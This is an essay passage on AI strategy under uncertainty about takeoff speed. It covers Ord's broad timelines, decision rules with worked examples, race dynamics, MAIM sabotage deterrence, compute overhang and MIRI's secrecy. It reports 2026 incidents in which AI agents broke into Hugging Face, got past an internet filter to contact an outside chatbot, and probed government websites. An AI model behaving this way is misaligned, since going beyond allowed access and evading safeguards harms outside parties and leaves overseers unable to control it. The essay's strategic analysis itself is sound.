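Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report and Forethought both compare early AI with late AI, so their results don't automatically apply to sudden and gradual takeoffs. But short timelines and fast takeoffs probably go together, for two reasons. First, AI could speed up its own progress through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories, and Forethought expects the faster of these feedback loops to be automated earlier. Second, if each improvement in AI is difficult and slow, AI will take longer both to reach human level and to go beyond it.

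Forethought's method carries over well to takeoff speed, but its ratios of 1.29 and 1.54 shouldn't be reused, because they include factors that depend on the date, such as China's progress in making chips. Forethought expects slower takeoffs to give institutions more warning and to make coups somewhat less likely, so avoiding an AI takeover is probably worth less in a sudden takeoff, where a few people may end up with all the power anyway. If the ratios did hold for takeoff speed, they would raise the break-even probability from 9% to between 11 and 13% when gradual takeoffs get ten times as much work, and from 1% to about 1.5% at most when they get a hundred times as much. This change matters much less than the amount of work done in each scenario.

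The estimates of total work don't transfer well from timelines to takeoff speed, because a timeline determines how long people have before takeoff starts, while takeoff speed determines how long they have afterwards. Suppose researchers do 100 units of safety work a year until takeoff starts, and a gradual takeoff adds another 10,000 units. If takeoff starts in two years, total work is 200 units in the sudden case and 10,200 in the gradual case, and the break-even probability is about 2%. If takeoff starts in twenty years, the totals are 2,000 and 12,000, and the break-even probability is about 14%.

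The case for aiming work at an unlikely sudden takeoff is therefore strongest if takeoff may start soon. If takeoff is only a year away, almost all the work that could help in a sudden one has to happen within that year, and only people who can already do that work will be much help.

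## Does preparing for a sudden takeoff distort priorities?

If many people aim their work at a sudden takeoff, other work goes undone. Critics worry that projects that take years to produce results and harms that build up slowly will be neglected, and that plans will suit only today's companies and governments. They also worry that people who predict disaster in a particular year will lose their audience if it doesn't happen.

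Toby Ord, who co-wrote the 2014 note on takeoff speed with Cotton-Barratt, sets out much of this objection in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). The essay is about when AI will arrive, so some of it applies to sudden takeoffs only if they come soon. Ord doubts that a sudden takeoff will happen. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he said that an intelligence explosion caused by AI improving itself is unlikely but credible, and that the possibility is one of the biggest issues in AI.

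### Broad timelines

Ord thinks people should have broad timelines, which spread probability over a wide range of dates, rather than short or long ones. Experts from many fields have disagreed for years about when AI will transform the world. When two of them disagree, each should expect the other to have better judgment about half the time, so neither can justify a narrow forecast.

His own median date for transformative AI is 2038, but he sees a one in ten chance that it arrives within three years and a one in ten chance that it takes more than a century. He sets a high bar for "transformative", which to him means roughly AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the pace of science and technology.

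Ord finds similar breadth in the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, who is widely regarded as a leading believer in short timelines. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord divided the forecast by American presidential terms and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later terms. A policymaker told only "four years" would probably take it to mean three to five.

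As of July, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival within nine months, a median of about four years and a 90% chance within 14 years. These figures predate METR's November report, and his forecast has probably moved earlier since. That weakens Ord's best example but doesn't affect the broader disagreement among experts.

Wiblin also argued that forecasters such as Kokotajlo have modelled fast scenarios in much more detail than slow ones, and that the probability they give to late dates may therefore be little more than an allowance for the unknown. This criticism seems fair, so nobody should treat a 10% chance of arrival after 2040 as a careful estimate.

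Ord also objects that many such forecasts give the date when AI *could* arrive if nobody interfered, while planners usually need the date when it *will* arrive. For example, a researcher might be choosing between refining today's alignment methods and looking for new ones with stronger guarantees. If governments decide to stop development until 2035, she has time for the new methods, even if companies could have built the technology much sooner. The AI Futures dates assume that nobody slows down, so anyone using them as a deadline should allow for a possible slowdown.

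### Hedging or betting?

Ord recommends hedging, or giving early AI somewhat more effort than its probability alone would warrant, because it would arrive when people are least prepared. He contrasts this with betting, or acting as if AI will come early and neglecting every other possibility. In the running example, the mixed plan is a hedge because, compared with gradual-first, it gives up 10 points in a gradual takeoff to gain 15 in a sudden one. The sudden-only plan is a bet because it scores either 60 or nothing.

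He thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge far too little, and in the interview he called this the bigger mistake. But professionals who already work on AI safety hedge strongly, and some may have started to bet.

Ord admits that his evidence for this is thin, because nobody has a full list of what these people work on. He sees many more calls for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones. He also told Wiblin that some people want everyone to do only work that pays off within a year. Wiblin hadn't heard anyone go that far, and Ord accepted that such people may only want to nudge others towards quicker projects.

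A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Broad Timelines* argued that people in the field still hedge too little against AI arriving early. The reader thought too many researchers try to solve alignment and too few try to buy more time, although alignment is harder to solve if time is short. The reader had also seen almost no research on how to solve other problems if AI came early. *Broad Timelines* and the reader could both be right, since people can talk constantly about short timelines while doing work that needs long ones.

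Ord doesn't think each person should prepare for every date. Someone who can do useful safety research now should carry on, and someone with a good chance of a senior government post in ten years shouldn't give up that path. But a government has to prepare for the whole range of dates. Ord compares its position to that of a town near a volcano when experts disagree about whether an eruption is one year away or more than ten. Some ministers would use that disagreement to justify assuming the later date. A sensible mayor would write an evacuation plan, which could be ready within the year, and also start on the earthworks to divert the lava, which would take longer.

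### A book that might come too late

Ord's main example of slow work is a book, which he estimates takes about five years to have an effect, counting planning, getting a publisher, writing, printing and a year or more for people to read it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. He assumes the book is worthless if transformative AI arrives first, so it keeps about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have.

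More generally, if F is the chance that transformative AI arrives before a project pays off, the project keeps 1 − F of its value. To beat a project that pays off at once, it must be

1 / (1 − F)

times as valuable. That is 1.25 times for Ord, twice for someone who thinks the chance is 50%, and ten times for someone who thinks it is 90%.

Ord thinks gaps of that size between projects are fairly common. In 2009 he and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago he had to ask Allan Dafoe what "AI governance" meant, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. But these successes were chosen with hindsight. Most new organisations and books never multiply anyone's effort tenfold, and a planner should count the failures too. Ord also concedes that work on AI safety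 is worth more today because so few people do it. If that makes a quick project three times as valuable, the book has to be 3.75 times as valuable as the quick project would otherwise have been. He guesses that about half of the people whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it.

Ord suspects that many people avoid slow projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI arrived while their book was being printed. He says no textbook on rationality recommends choosing this way. That is a little too strong, since minimax regret is a textbook rule, but the rule doesn't support the feeling either. Suppose the book scores 10 if AI comes late and 0 if it comes within five years, while a quick project scores 3 in both cases. The most you could regret is 3 points if you choose the book and 7 if you choose the quick project, so minimax regret favors the book.

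| Project | Score if AI comes within five years | Score if AI comes later | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 0 | 10 | **3** |
| Quick project | **3** | 3 | 7 |

Minimax regret favours the book, because it also counts the regret of someone who skipped the book and then had plenty of time. Expected value favours the book unless the chance of early AI is above 70%. Only maximin rejects the book however likely early AI is.

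People can therefore drop slow work for two reasons. Someone who follows maximin drops it because a worst-case rule ignores how good the other cases could be. Someone who maximises expected value drops this book only if she thinks early AI is very likely, and if she is wrong about that, better forecasting would correct the mistake. Ord's one-in-five figure is also a judgement, and the AI Futures Project's November estimates would cut the book's value by much more than a fifth.

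### Should most people still work on early AI?

Ryan Greenblatt wrote the leading critical reply on both the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. He agreed with much of the essay but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He estimated about a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five years.

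He gave other reasons to focus on early scenarios besides the leverage that comes from neglect. He argued that they are easier to plan for because less will have changed, and that they are riskier, which he thinks makes most kinds of work matter more. He also thinks people reason better about concrete, nearby problems. He expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if timelines turn out to be long, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if they turn out to be short. The counterargument he found most sympathetic was that people trying to improve the future beyond survival may have more influence if AI comes late, though he doubted it.

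In the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines*, another reader challenged the claim that "short timelines work" does little harm. This reader wrote that companies such as Anthropic reason that AI may come soon and that they should therefore be at the frontier to make it safe, and then they push the frontier forward. Another commenter replied that AI companies would race whatever reasons they gave, because their structures don't let them stop. Someone else pointed out that individual employees still choose to work there, and donors to fund them, partly because of such reasons. That seems right, and it means that the harm depends on the kind of work, since testing a shutdown procedure is very different from building a stronger model.

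In the July interview, Ord agreed with almost all of Greenblatt's points, and said he had perhaps concentrated too much on the risk that slow work comes too late. But he didn't think the points applied to everyone. He thought a researcher like Greenblatt should keep doing his current work. Someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior AI policy job by 2035 should probably keep going too, and so should Yoshua Bengio, who is working on a different approach to alignment that might offer stronger guarantees. If governments ever want a treaty to delay superintelligence, such an approach would let them argue that a delay doesn't mean giving up the benefits.

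Ord and Greenblatt disagree more about numbers than about principles. Suppose early AI is riskier, as Greenblatt says, so that the quick project scores 6 if AI comes early and still 3 if it comes late. The book now has the higher expected value only if the chance of early AI is below about 54%. At Ord's 20%, the book scores 8 and the quick project scores 3.6. At 50%, the book scores 5 and the quick project scores 4.5. A modest change in the guessed scores would reverse the ranking at 50% but not at 20%.

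Greenblatt's point that short-timelines work transfers well answers only part of Ord's objection, because the main loss in a long-timelines world is the work people didn't do. If a hundred students skip their doctorates to help with urgent projects, those projects may still be useful in 2040, but the field will have fewer people trained in depth.

### Plans for today's world

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the United States will probably have the same president, and the same companies will probably lead. Ord thinks that world would probably resemble *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a laboratory recklessly lets AI improve itself. By 2035, different companies might lead, perhaps because an investment bubble had burst. Export controls on chips might have backfired by giving China 13 years to build its own industry, and China might have invaded Taiwan, where most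 of the West's advanced chips come from. Unemployment could be in double digits, and politicians might win votes by slowing AI down.

Ord concludes that people who take later dates seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever now runs the leading companies or governments, more open to policies that look impossible today, and less occupied with daily news about which company is ahead. The date can also completely change the value of some projects. Ord says a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI is two years away, but might be the most important project if it is ten years away.

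Much of the distortion that critics complain about has little to do with takeoff speed. It comes from assuming that takeoff is near, as people who prepare for a sudden one often do. A sudden takeoff could begin in 2040, and someone preparing for that would have no reason to rely on today's companies and would have time to write a book or found a field. A government can give the power to halt a training run to an office, which will still exist when today's laboratories have gone, whereas an agreement with three named companies may have to be renegotiated after each merger.

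### Slow harms and normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity, the car and the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades to spread. As Derek Thompson explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), "normal" didn't mean boring or unimportant. Because they expect AI to spread slowly too, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, instead of planning around superintelligence. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be normal.

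They draw attention to harms that nobody will notice in a single week, such as growing inequality. As an example of the neglect, Wiblin said in his interview with Ord that he knew of no organisation whose mission was to work out what society should do when there is no work left for people. Building a credible one would take several years, and he thought it would be sad if nobody tried for that reason.

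A planner who follows maximin will neglect slow harms as long as she scores them as milder than a sudden disaster. In the running example, sudden-first scores 50 in a gradual takeoff and 30 in a sudden one, so only the 30 matters under maximin. But a gradual takeoff can end very badly, for instance if a few people slowly gain power and never give it up. If sudden-first does nothing to prevent this and scores only 5 in a gradual takeoff, the planner will choose the mixed plan instead. The neglect comes partly from the rule and partly from the assumption that the worst outcome must be a sudden one.

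Narayanan and Kapoor's approach has the opposite weakness. A government that leaves sudden takeoff out of the scenarios it considers will always pick gradual-first. Leaving it out was easier to defend in April 2025 than after METR's report in November 2026. Critics can also point to July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face long before most of the economy had adopted such systems. A defender could reply that better security is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor want, and that faster research inside a laboratory doesn't show that AI will spread quickly outside it.

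Ord makes a similar point to the defender's. He compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who would still lack the experience and trust needed to run a large company. He thinks gaining these might take six months to twenty years, depending on the job. The economy could therefore change slowly even after a sudden takeoff, in which case governments would need plans for both the takeoff and the slow change. This is less reassuring about loss of control, since an AI system could do great damage before it was ready to run a large company.

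In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens suspects that the essay she criticizes is popular mainly because people, herself included, would like it to be true. Her suspicion doesn't show that the essay is wrong, but it resembles Ord's worry about ministers who hear that experts disagree and pick the view that requires the least of them.

### When the year passes quietly

*AI 2027* is the clearest example of the risk to credibility. Ord notes that many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction, although it was meant as an important illustration. He expects some people to dismiss its authors, and perhaps everyone who worries about AI, once 2027 ends without a catastrophe. He says most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

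In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one of the scenario's authors explained that 2027 seemed plausible enough and had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time he moved his median to 2028, changing the year would have meant rewriting a nearly finished draft. Eli Lifland's median was 2031. One reader replied that a later year would have kept the scenario relevant for longer. Another thought it could be prudent to warn people about serious dangers that might come much sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below half.

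Both have a point, but anyone who names the most likely year in a broad forecast will usually be wrong. Kokotajlo's early 2026 figures implied a 73% chance that his most likely year would end without AI that matched top experts. Ord worries that after such a missed forecast, the people who understood the danger may be ignored for ten years if AI doesn't arrive until the late 2030s. They would then have less influence just when a treaty or a strict law had become possible.

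This damage comes from presenting a scenario worth preparing for as if it were a forecast. Maximin and expected value aren't the cause, since neither requires a planner to tell anyone that a sudden takeoff is likely. Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. The reader who asked him for advice thought this would work for policymakers but less well for friends.

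The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is now conditional on nobody deliberately slowing down. If companies slow down and the year passes quietly, the forecasters could fairly say they were never wrong, but most people who remember the date probably won't remember the condition.

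## Can preparing for a sudden takeoff help to cause one?

Takeoff speed depends partly on what companies and governments do, and they act on what they expect to happen. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recognized this problem in 2014, when they warned people choosing a strategy not to assume a sudden takeoff. The worked examples have mostly left it out, treating takeoff speed as a fact that the planner doesn't know and can't change.

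Preparing for a sudden takeoff could make one more likely. A company that hears that AI will soon improve itself has a reason to build such a system before its rivals do. A government that thinks it has only a short window may drop safety rules to save time. If it starts a crash programme, another government may feel threatened and start one too. Even a pause on training could make a sudden takeoff more likely if chips pile up in the meantime and the next model uses them all at once.

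### When the plan moves the odds

Expected value, maximin and minimax regret, as people usually state them, all assume that the planner's choice doesn't affect which state of the world is the true one. For expected value, the correction is easy to write down. The planner replaces p(s) with p(s | c), the probability of state s if she adopts plan c, and picks the plan with the highest value of

the sum, over every state s, of p(s | c) × w(c, s).

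At a 50% chance of sudden takeoff, the mixed plan has an expected score of 47.5 and gradual-first has 45, so she picks mixed. But suppose adopting the mixed plan alarms rivals and raises the chance to 60%. Mixed then scores 43, less than gradual-first, which still scores 45 because it does not alarm rivals. The two plans tie if mixed raises the chance to about 56%.

| Chance of sudden takeoff before any reaction | Gradual-first | Mixed, if rivals don't react | Rise in the chance that would make mixed lose |
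|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52 | 52 | any |
| 50% | 45 | 47.5 | more than 5.6 points |
| 60% | 38 | 43 | more than 11.1 points |
| 70% | 31 | 38.5 | more than 16.7 points |
| 80% | 24 | 34 | none is enough |

Nobody could detect a rise of six points, since a single report can move careful forecasters much further than that. A cautious planner who thinks the mixed plan might add as much as ten points to the chance of a sudden takeoff should choose it only if she initially puts that chance above 58%. If the plan had no effect on the chance, the threshold would be 40%. Preparation can also make a sudden takeoff less likely. If the mixed plan included measures that slowed AI down and cut the chance from 50% to 40%, its score would rise to 52.

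Maximin gives the same answer throughout because it doesn't use probabilities. It would select sudden-first even if adopting that plan raised the chance of sudden takeoff from 1% to 100%, giving a certain score of 30 instead of gradual-first's expected score of 79. Minimax regret likewise selects mixed regardless of how that plan changes the odds. A planner using either rule can add a scenario in which rivals race in response, but the rule still won't account for how much likelier her plan makes that scenario.

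Even discarding dominated plans can be a mistake. Earlier, the planner dropped a plan that scored 20 in a sudden takeoff and 60 in a gradual one, because the mixed plan did better in both. If the money in the dropped plan went to slowing AI down, and this cut the chance of a sudden takeoff from 50% to 10%, the plan's expected score would be 56 and it would easily beat the mixed plan.

### Warnings that attract builders

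People who explain why self-improving AI would be dangerous usually also explain why it would be powerful. GovAI warned in September that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. A regulator would see that as a reason for oversight, but a general or an investor might see it as a reason to build such an AI first.

Some people have drawn the second conclusion. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that most leading AI companies plan to automate their research. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that a temporary lead might become durable because AI can help to make smarter AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay "Situational Awareness" in 2024, warning that the survival of the free world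 was at stake and calling for a trillion dollars of new computing and energy capacity. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund, which reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

These examples don't show that anyone would have stayed away without the warnings. A company that employs expensive researchers can see for itself why it would want to automate their work, and I. J. Good had published the basic idea by 1966. The warnings probably have more influence on people outside the industry, such as ministers and generals, who would otherwise have paid little attention.

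### How a short window becomes a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned early on that talk of an AI race, like an actual race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. Their short paper assesses what might go wrong but doesn't measure whether such talk has these effects.

According to Transformer, three ideas spread together among American policymakers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022: that human-level AI was close, that takeoff would be fast, and that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance. The Biden administration concluded that it had to stop China from getting there first, and relied mainly on restricting China's access to advanced chips.

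But people can cite a race with China without expecting a sudden takeoff. Mark Zuckerberg did so in the Senate in 2018 to argue against restrictions on facial recognition. Officials under President Trump kept citing it even though several of them rejected the idea that human-level AI was near. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called that idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." Opponents of SB 1047, the California bill that Tokson supported, warned voters that the bill would let China take the lead. Officials and companies that want less regulation can make this argument whatever anyone believes about takeoff speed, so people who prepare for a sudden takeoff aren't to blame for the whole race.

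Beliefs about the rival may matter more than beliefs about the technology. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, a state falling behind has a strong motive for war. Racing would also make it easier to lose control of the AI and would put liberal democracy at risk. They call the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only because it fears that the other won't.

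Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two countries scores 10 if both hold back, 3 if both race, 7 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. Each should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. A report that lowered both countries' estimates of that likelihood from 60% to 40% would start a race that neither wanted. If racing alone scored 12, each country would race whatever it believed about the other, so alarming reports would not affect whether they raced.

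The evidence on China fits a trust dilemma better, though it isn't proof of one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy focuses on spreading applications through industry and never mentions human-level AI or superintelligence. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States hasn't raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. They fear that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold.

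At least one account describes that happening on a small scale. The White House published its AI Action Plan during a 2025 conference in Shanghai, and the plan's opening line described a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, an American researcher who attended, told *Transformer* that a Chinese participant had said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, reported second hand. Much of the case that the race is largely an American story also comes from one researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper and the research behind the *Transformer* article, and whom Rendall and colleagues cite repeatedly. A secret Chinese programme would leave little public evidence.

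Racing could make takeoff faster as well as earlier, because companies under pressure test less. In a hypothetical series of ten AI generations, each helps to build the next. The first takes eight weeks of research and each later one takes a quarter less time than the one before, so the research takes about 30 weeks in all. Testing each generation for six weeks brings the total to about 90 weeks. A company that dropped the tests to keep up with a rival would cut the takeoff from about 90 weeks to 30 without any change in the technology. As research speeds up, testing takes up a larger share of the total time, and companies are more tempted to skip it.

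Anthropic's policy shows how competition can weaken a commitment to pause. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that in February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. If two companies that are level with each other both adopt this rule, neither will pause, though each can reasonably argue that pausing alone would hand the lead to someone less careful. The change is good evidence that rivalry affects even a company founded by people worried about safety, but weaker evidence about the effects of preparing for a sudden takeoff, because ordinary commercial rivalry would have had a similar effect.

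The atomic bomb is a precedent. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) recounts that the United States built the bomb partly because it feared a German one, and that scientists were still unsure about the potential for catastrophe when they first tested it in July 1945. Germany had surrendered two months before the test. A government that starts a crash programme because of a rival may not stop when the rival drops out.

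### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang looked for a way to prevent one state's preparations from setting off a race. They warned that an American crash programme to build superintelligence would alarm China and provoke it to respond. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a company with large Pentagon contracts. In January 2025, Wang had paid for a full-page newspaper advertisement with the message "America Must Win the AI War".

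*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state would try to stop a rival from coming close to superintelligence, since the rival might then be able to defeat it completely. The state would spy on the project, attack it online and, if necessary, bomb the data centres. The paper proposes that governments use this threat as a deterrent, in a system it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would make clear which kinds of AI project they would sabotage, agree on steps between a warning and an attack, and let each other inspect data centres. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be fully automated AI research. A planner who adopted this strategy would be preparing for a sudden takeoff in order to make one less likely.

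In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the threat would work, because deterrence needs common knowledge. Each state must believe that its rival takes superintelligence seriously, will act to stop it, and would either succeed or start a total war. States have often failed to act against a rival's nuclear programme, which is a much clearer danger than superintelligence, and North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would stop it. He also thinks it unwise to race in a way that forces a response from a rival that hadn't been trying very hard.

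These objections are in tension. The threat is credible only if everyone believes that a sudden takeoff is possible and that winning one would be decisive, and spreading that belief may start the race. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics that national security officials already understand the stakes, so the danger of conflict comes from superintelligence itself. That is plausible for American officials but harder to check for Chinese ones. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a state under threat would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. But a state that expected sabotage might instead try to finish before anyone noticed, which would favour the fastest takeoff it could manage.

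David Abecassis, another critic, argues that self-improving AI might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months or years. If they are right, deterrence might work in a gradual takeoff or a slower sudden one, but it would fail in the fastest takeoffs, which worst-case planners fear most.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote the 2026 paper on racing with a third author, had compared the options in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They thought that racing and deterrence would each raise the risk of nuclear war, but couldn't say which would raise it more. They also expected deterrence to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms would make advanced AI easier to build.

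In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could help stability, while Miles Brundage argues that unbridled competition invites disaster. The contributors disagree about whether the greatest danger lies in the uncertain period before human-level AI arrives or in the race itself. Anyone who most fears the uncertain period has a reason to want it over quickly, even if that makes the takeoff faster.

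### Restraint in 2026

Warnings can also lead people to slow down. Examples from 2026 include a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. In it, he proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to set a pace and promised to match that commitment.

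The companies also paused some of their work. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused some of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models.

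If belief in a sudden takeoff always led to racing, the leading companies would not have done any of this. Anthropic's offer and OpenAI's promise to match it also fit a trust dilemma, where each side will hold back if the other does. But a company loses little of its lead by letting evaluators in, so the exchange is weaker evidence about whether either would give up months of progress.

Most of the pauses followed accidents, so they are poor evidence that forecasts of a sudden takeoff caused restraint. OpenAI's August pause came after its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links the September pause to an agent that got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites. Amodei's essay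 appeared less than two weeks before that pause and may have made it easier to announce, but nobody can separate the essay's effect from that of the accidents.

It is also too early to tell whether the calls for restraint slowed progress overall. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but it was comparing the period since October 2025 with earlier progress, so most of what it measured happened before the essay. The reaction outside the two companies was mixed. Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. Trump replied to the calls for caution with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The warning seems to have made some people more careful and others more determined to win, so its net effect could be to raise or lower the odds of a sudden takeoff.

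An accident, unlike a forecast, gives rivals the same evidence at the same time. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Anthropic didn't have to trust OpenAI's opinion about the danger. A planner who wants to warn people without starting a race might therefore do better to publish test results and incident reports than predictions of when someone will win.

### Would a pause make the jump bigger?

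Some people at AI companies have argued that slowing down now would make a sudden takeoff more likely. Altman wrote in "Planning for AGI and beyond" that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum essay by two outsiders, gives the strongest case they could make for this view, though neither fully accepted it.

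The essay argues that a gradual takeoff is safer, partly because developers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and that a takeoff is more likely to be gradual if it starts soon. When the essay appeared, only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all of them Western and most of them openly concerned about safety, so they might have been able to coordinate. They also had few spare chips. The essay also claims that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before one, because researchers can study very powerful systems directly once it is under way. If these claims are right, people should accept an earlier start in return for a longer takeoff.

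The point about spare chips is the hardware build-up argument, which many writers call "compute overhang". Suppose a developer's computing power doubles every six months, and a government bans large training runs for two years while the chip factories keep working. When the ban ends, the developer has 16 times as much computing power as when it began and can use all of it for the next model. Without the ban, it might have gone through four smaller steps, and people could have tested the model at each one.

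One reader of the essay suggested that better algorithms matter about as much as better hardware, and that algorithms improve less while training is paused. By this estimate, a six-month pause now would lose only about three months during the takeoff, so it is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is more than twice as valuable as a month now. Another reader thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, in which case the pause would give up the equivalent of 30 months to gain six.

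These calculations assume that chips accumulate during the pause. The reader who gave the tenfold figure also noted that chip production relies on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so a few of those countries could slow production for everyone. If a pause also covered new chips, developers would have much less catching up to do afterward. And a pause called during the takeoff, after developers had built a powerful system they could study, would add time when, according to the argument, it is most valuable.

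The most basic objection in the discussion was that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. One reader replied that companies' actual choice is whether to accelerate. For example, in a world where alignment is hard and the technology allows a fast takeoff, the chance of survival is zero if companies accelerate and 1% if they don't. In a world where spare hardware matters a lot and alignment is merely tricky, accelerating raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the overall chance of survival is 25% if companies accelerate and 3% if they don't.

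This expected-value argument has the right form because it lets the plan affect the outcome, but nearly all of the result comes from the jump from 5% to 50%. With those figures, accelerating is the better choice even if the second world is only about 3% likely. The conclusion reverses if careful companies would survive just as often as hurried ones in the second world. The reader offered the figures as an illustration, and nobody has a model that could supply better ones.

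Several of the essay's premises have also become less plausible. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that prompted new calls in Washington to drop regulation. Critics of MAIM now estimate that China and the United States are only months apart in AI, so coordination among a few Western companies would no longer be enough. Anthropic's new policy on pauses suggests that the leading companies have become less willing to pause on their own. The essay itself noted that the case for hurrying weakens if competition intensifies.

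OpenAI's lobbying is hard to reconcile with Altman's reason for moving quickly. If a shortage of spare chips keeps takeoff gradual, building chips and data centres faster than developers can use them safely would undo that advantage. Yet Transformer reports that OpenAI, in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, gave the race with China as a reason to build data centres sooner.

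## Does takeoff uncertainty justify secrecy and insider positions?

Some people who fear a sudden takeoff keep their research private, in case someone uses it to build AI faster, or take jobs inside leading companies and governments, in case nobody else has time to act once takeoff begins. They do this instead of racing or calling for a pause, and they defend it as prudent, much as some companies defend racing.

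### MIRI stops publishing

The best-known decision to keep safety research private is MIRI's. In its *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, who ran the institute, announced that most new results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

Soares worried that a good theory of how to aim AI systems might also help people build stronger ones. He thought MIRI should share its results as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, which tracks the rounding errors in a calculation and so makes the answer more trustworthy but no quicker to reach. But the results might be more like probability theory, which can't sort photographs of cats on its own but which researchers relied on to develop the machine learning that can. Because it is hard to know in advance which kind of result a new insight will lead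 to, Soares wanted to delay publication, perhaps for a very long time.

He also expected secrecy to speed up the research. Staff had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose side effects they hadn't thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Soares thought outsiders would lose little, because half-formed ideas are hard to use. Few people could work from Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electricity until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations.

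This argument doesn't depend on takeoff speed. Soares argued from the need for haste and from uncertainty about AI timelines. He granted that accidentally helping other developers matters less if advanced AI is about to arrive, since they would have no time to use the new theory. But he didn't want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short. Like a worst-case planner, he was guarding against a bad case, which for him was that advanced AI would take a long time to arrive.

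### What openness does to a race

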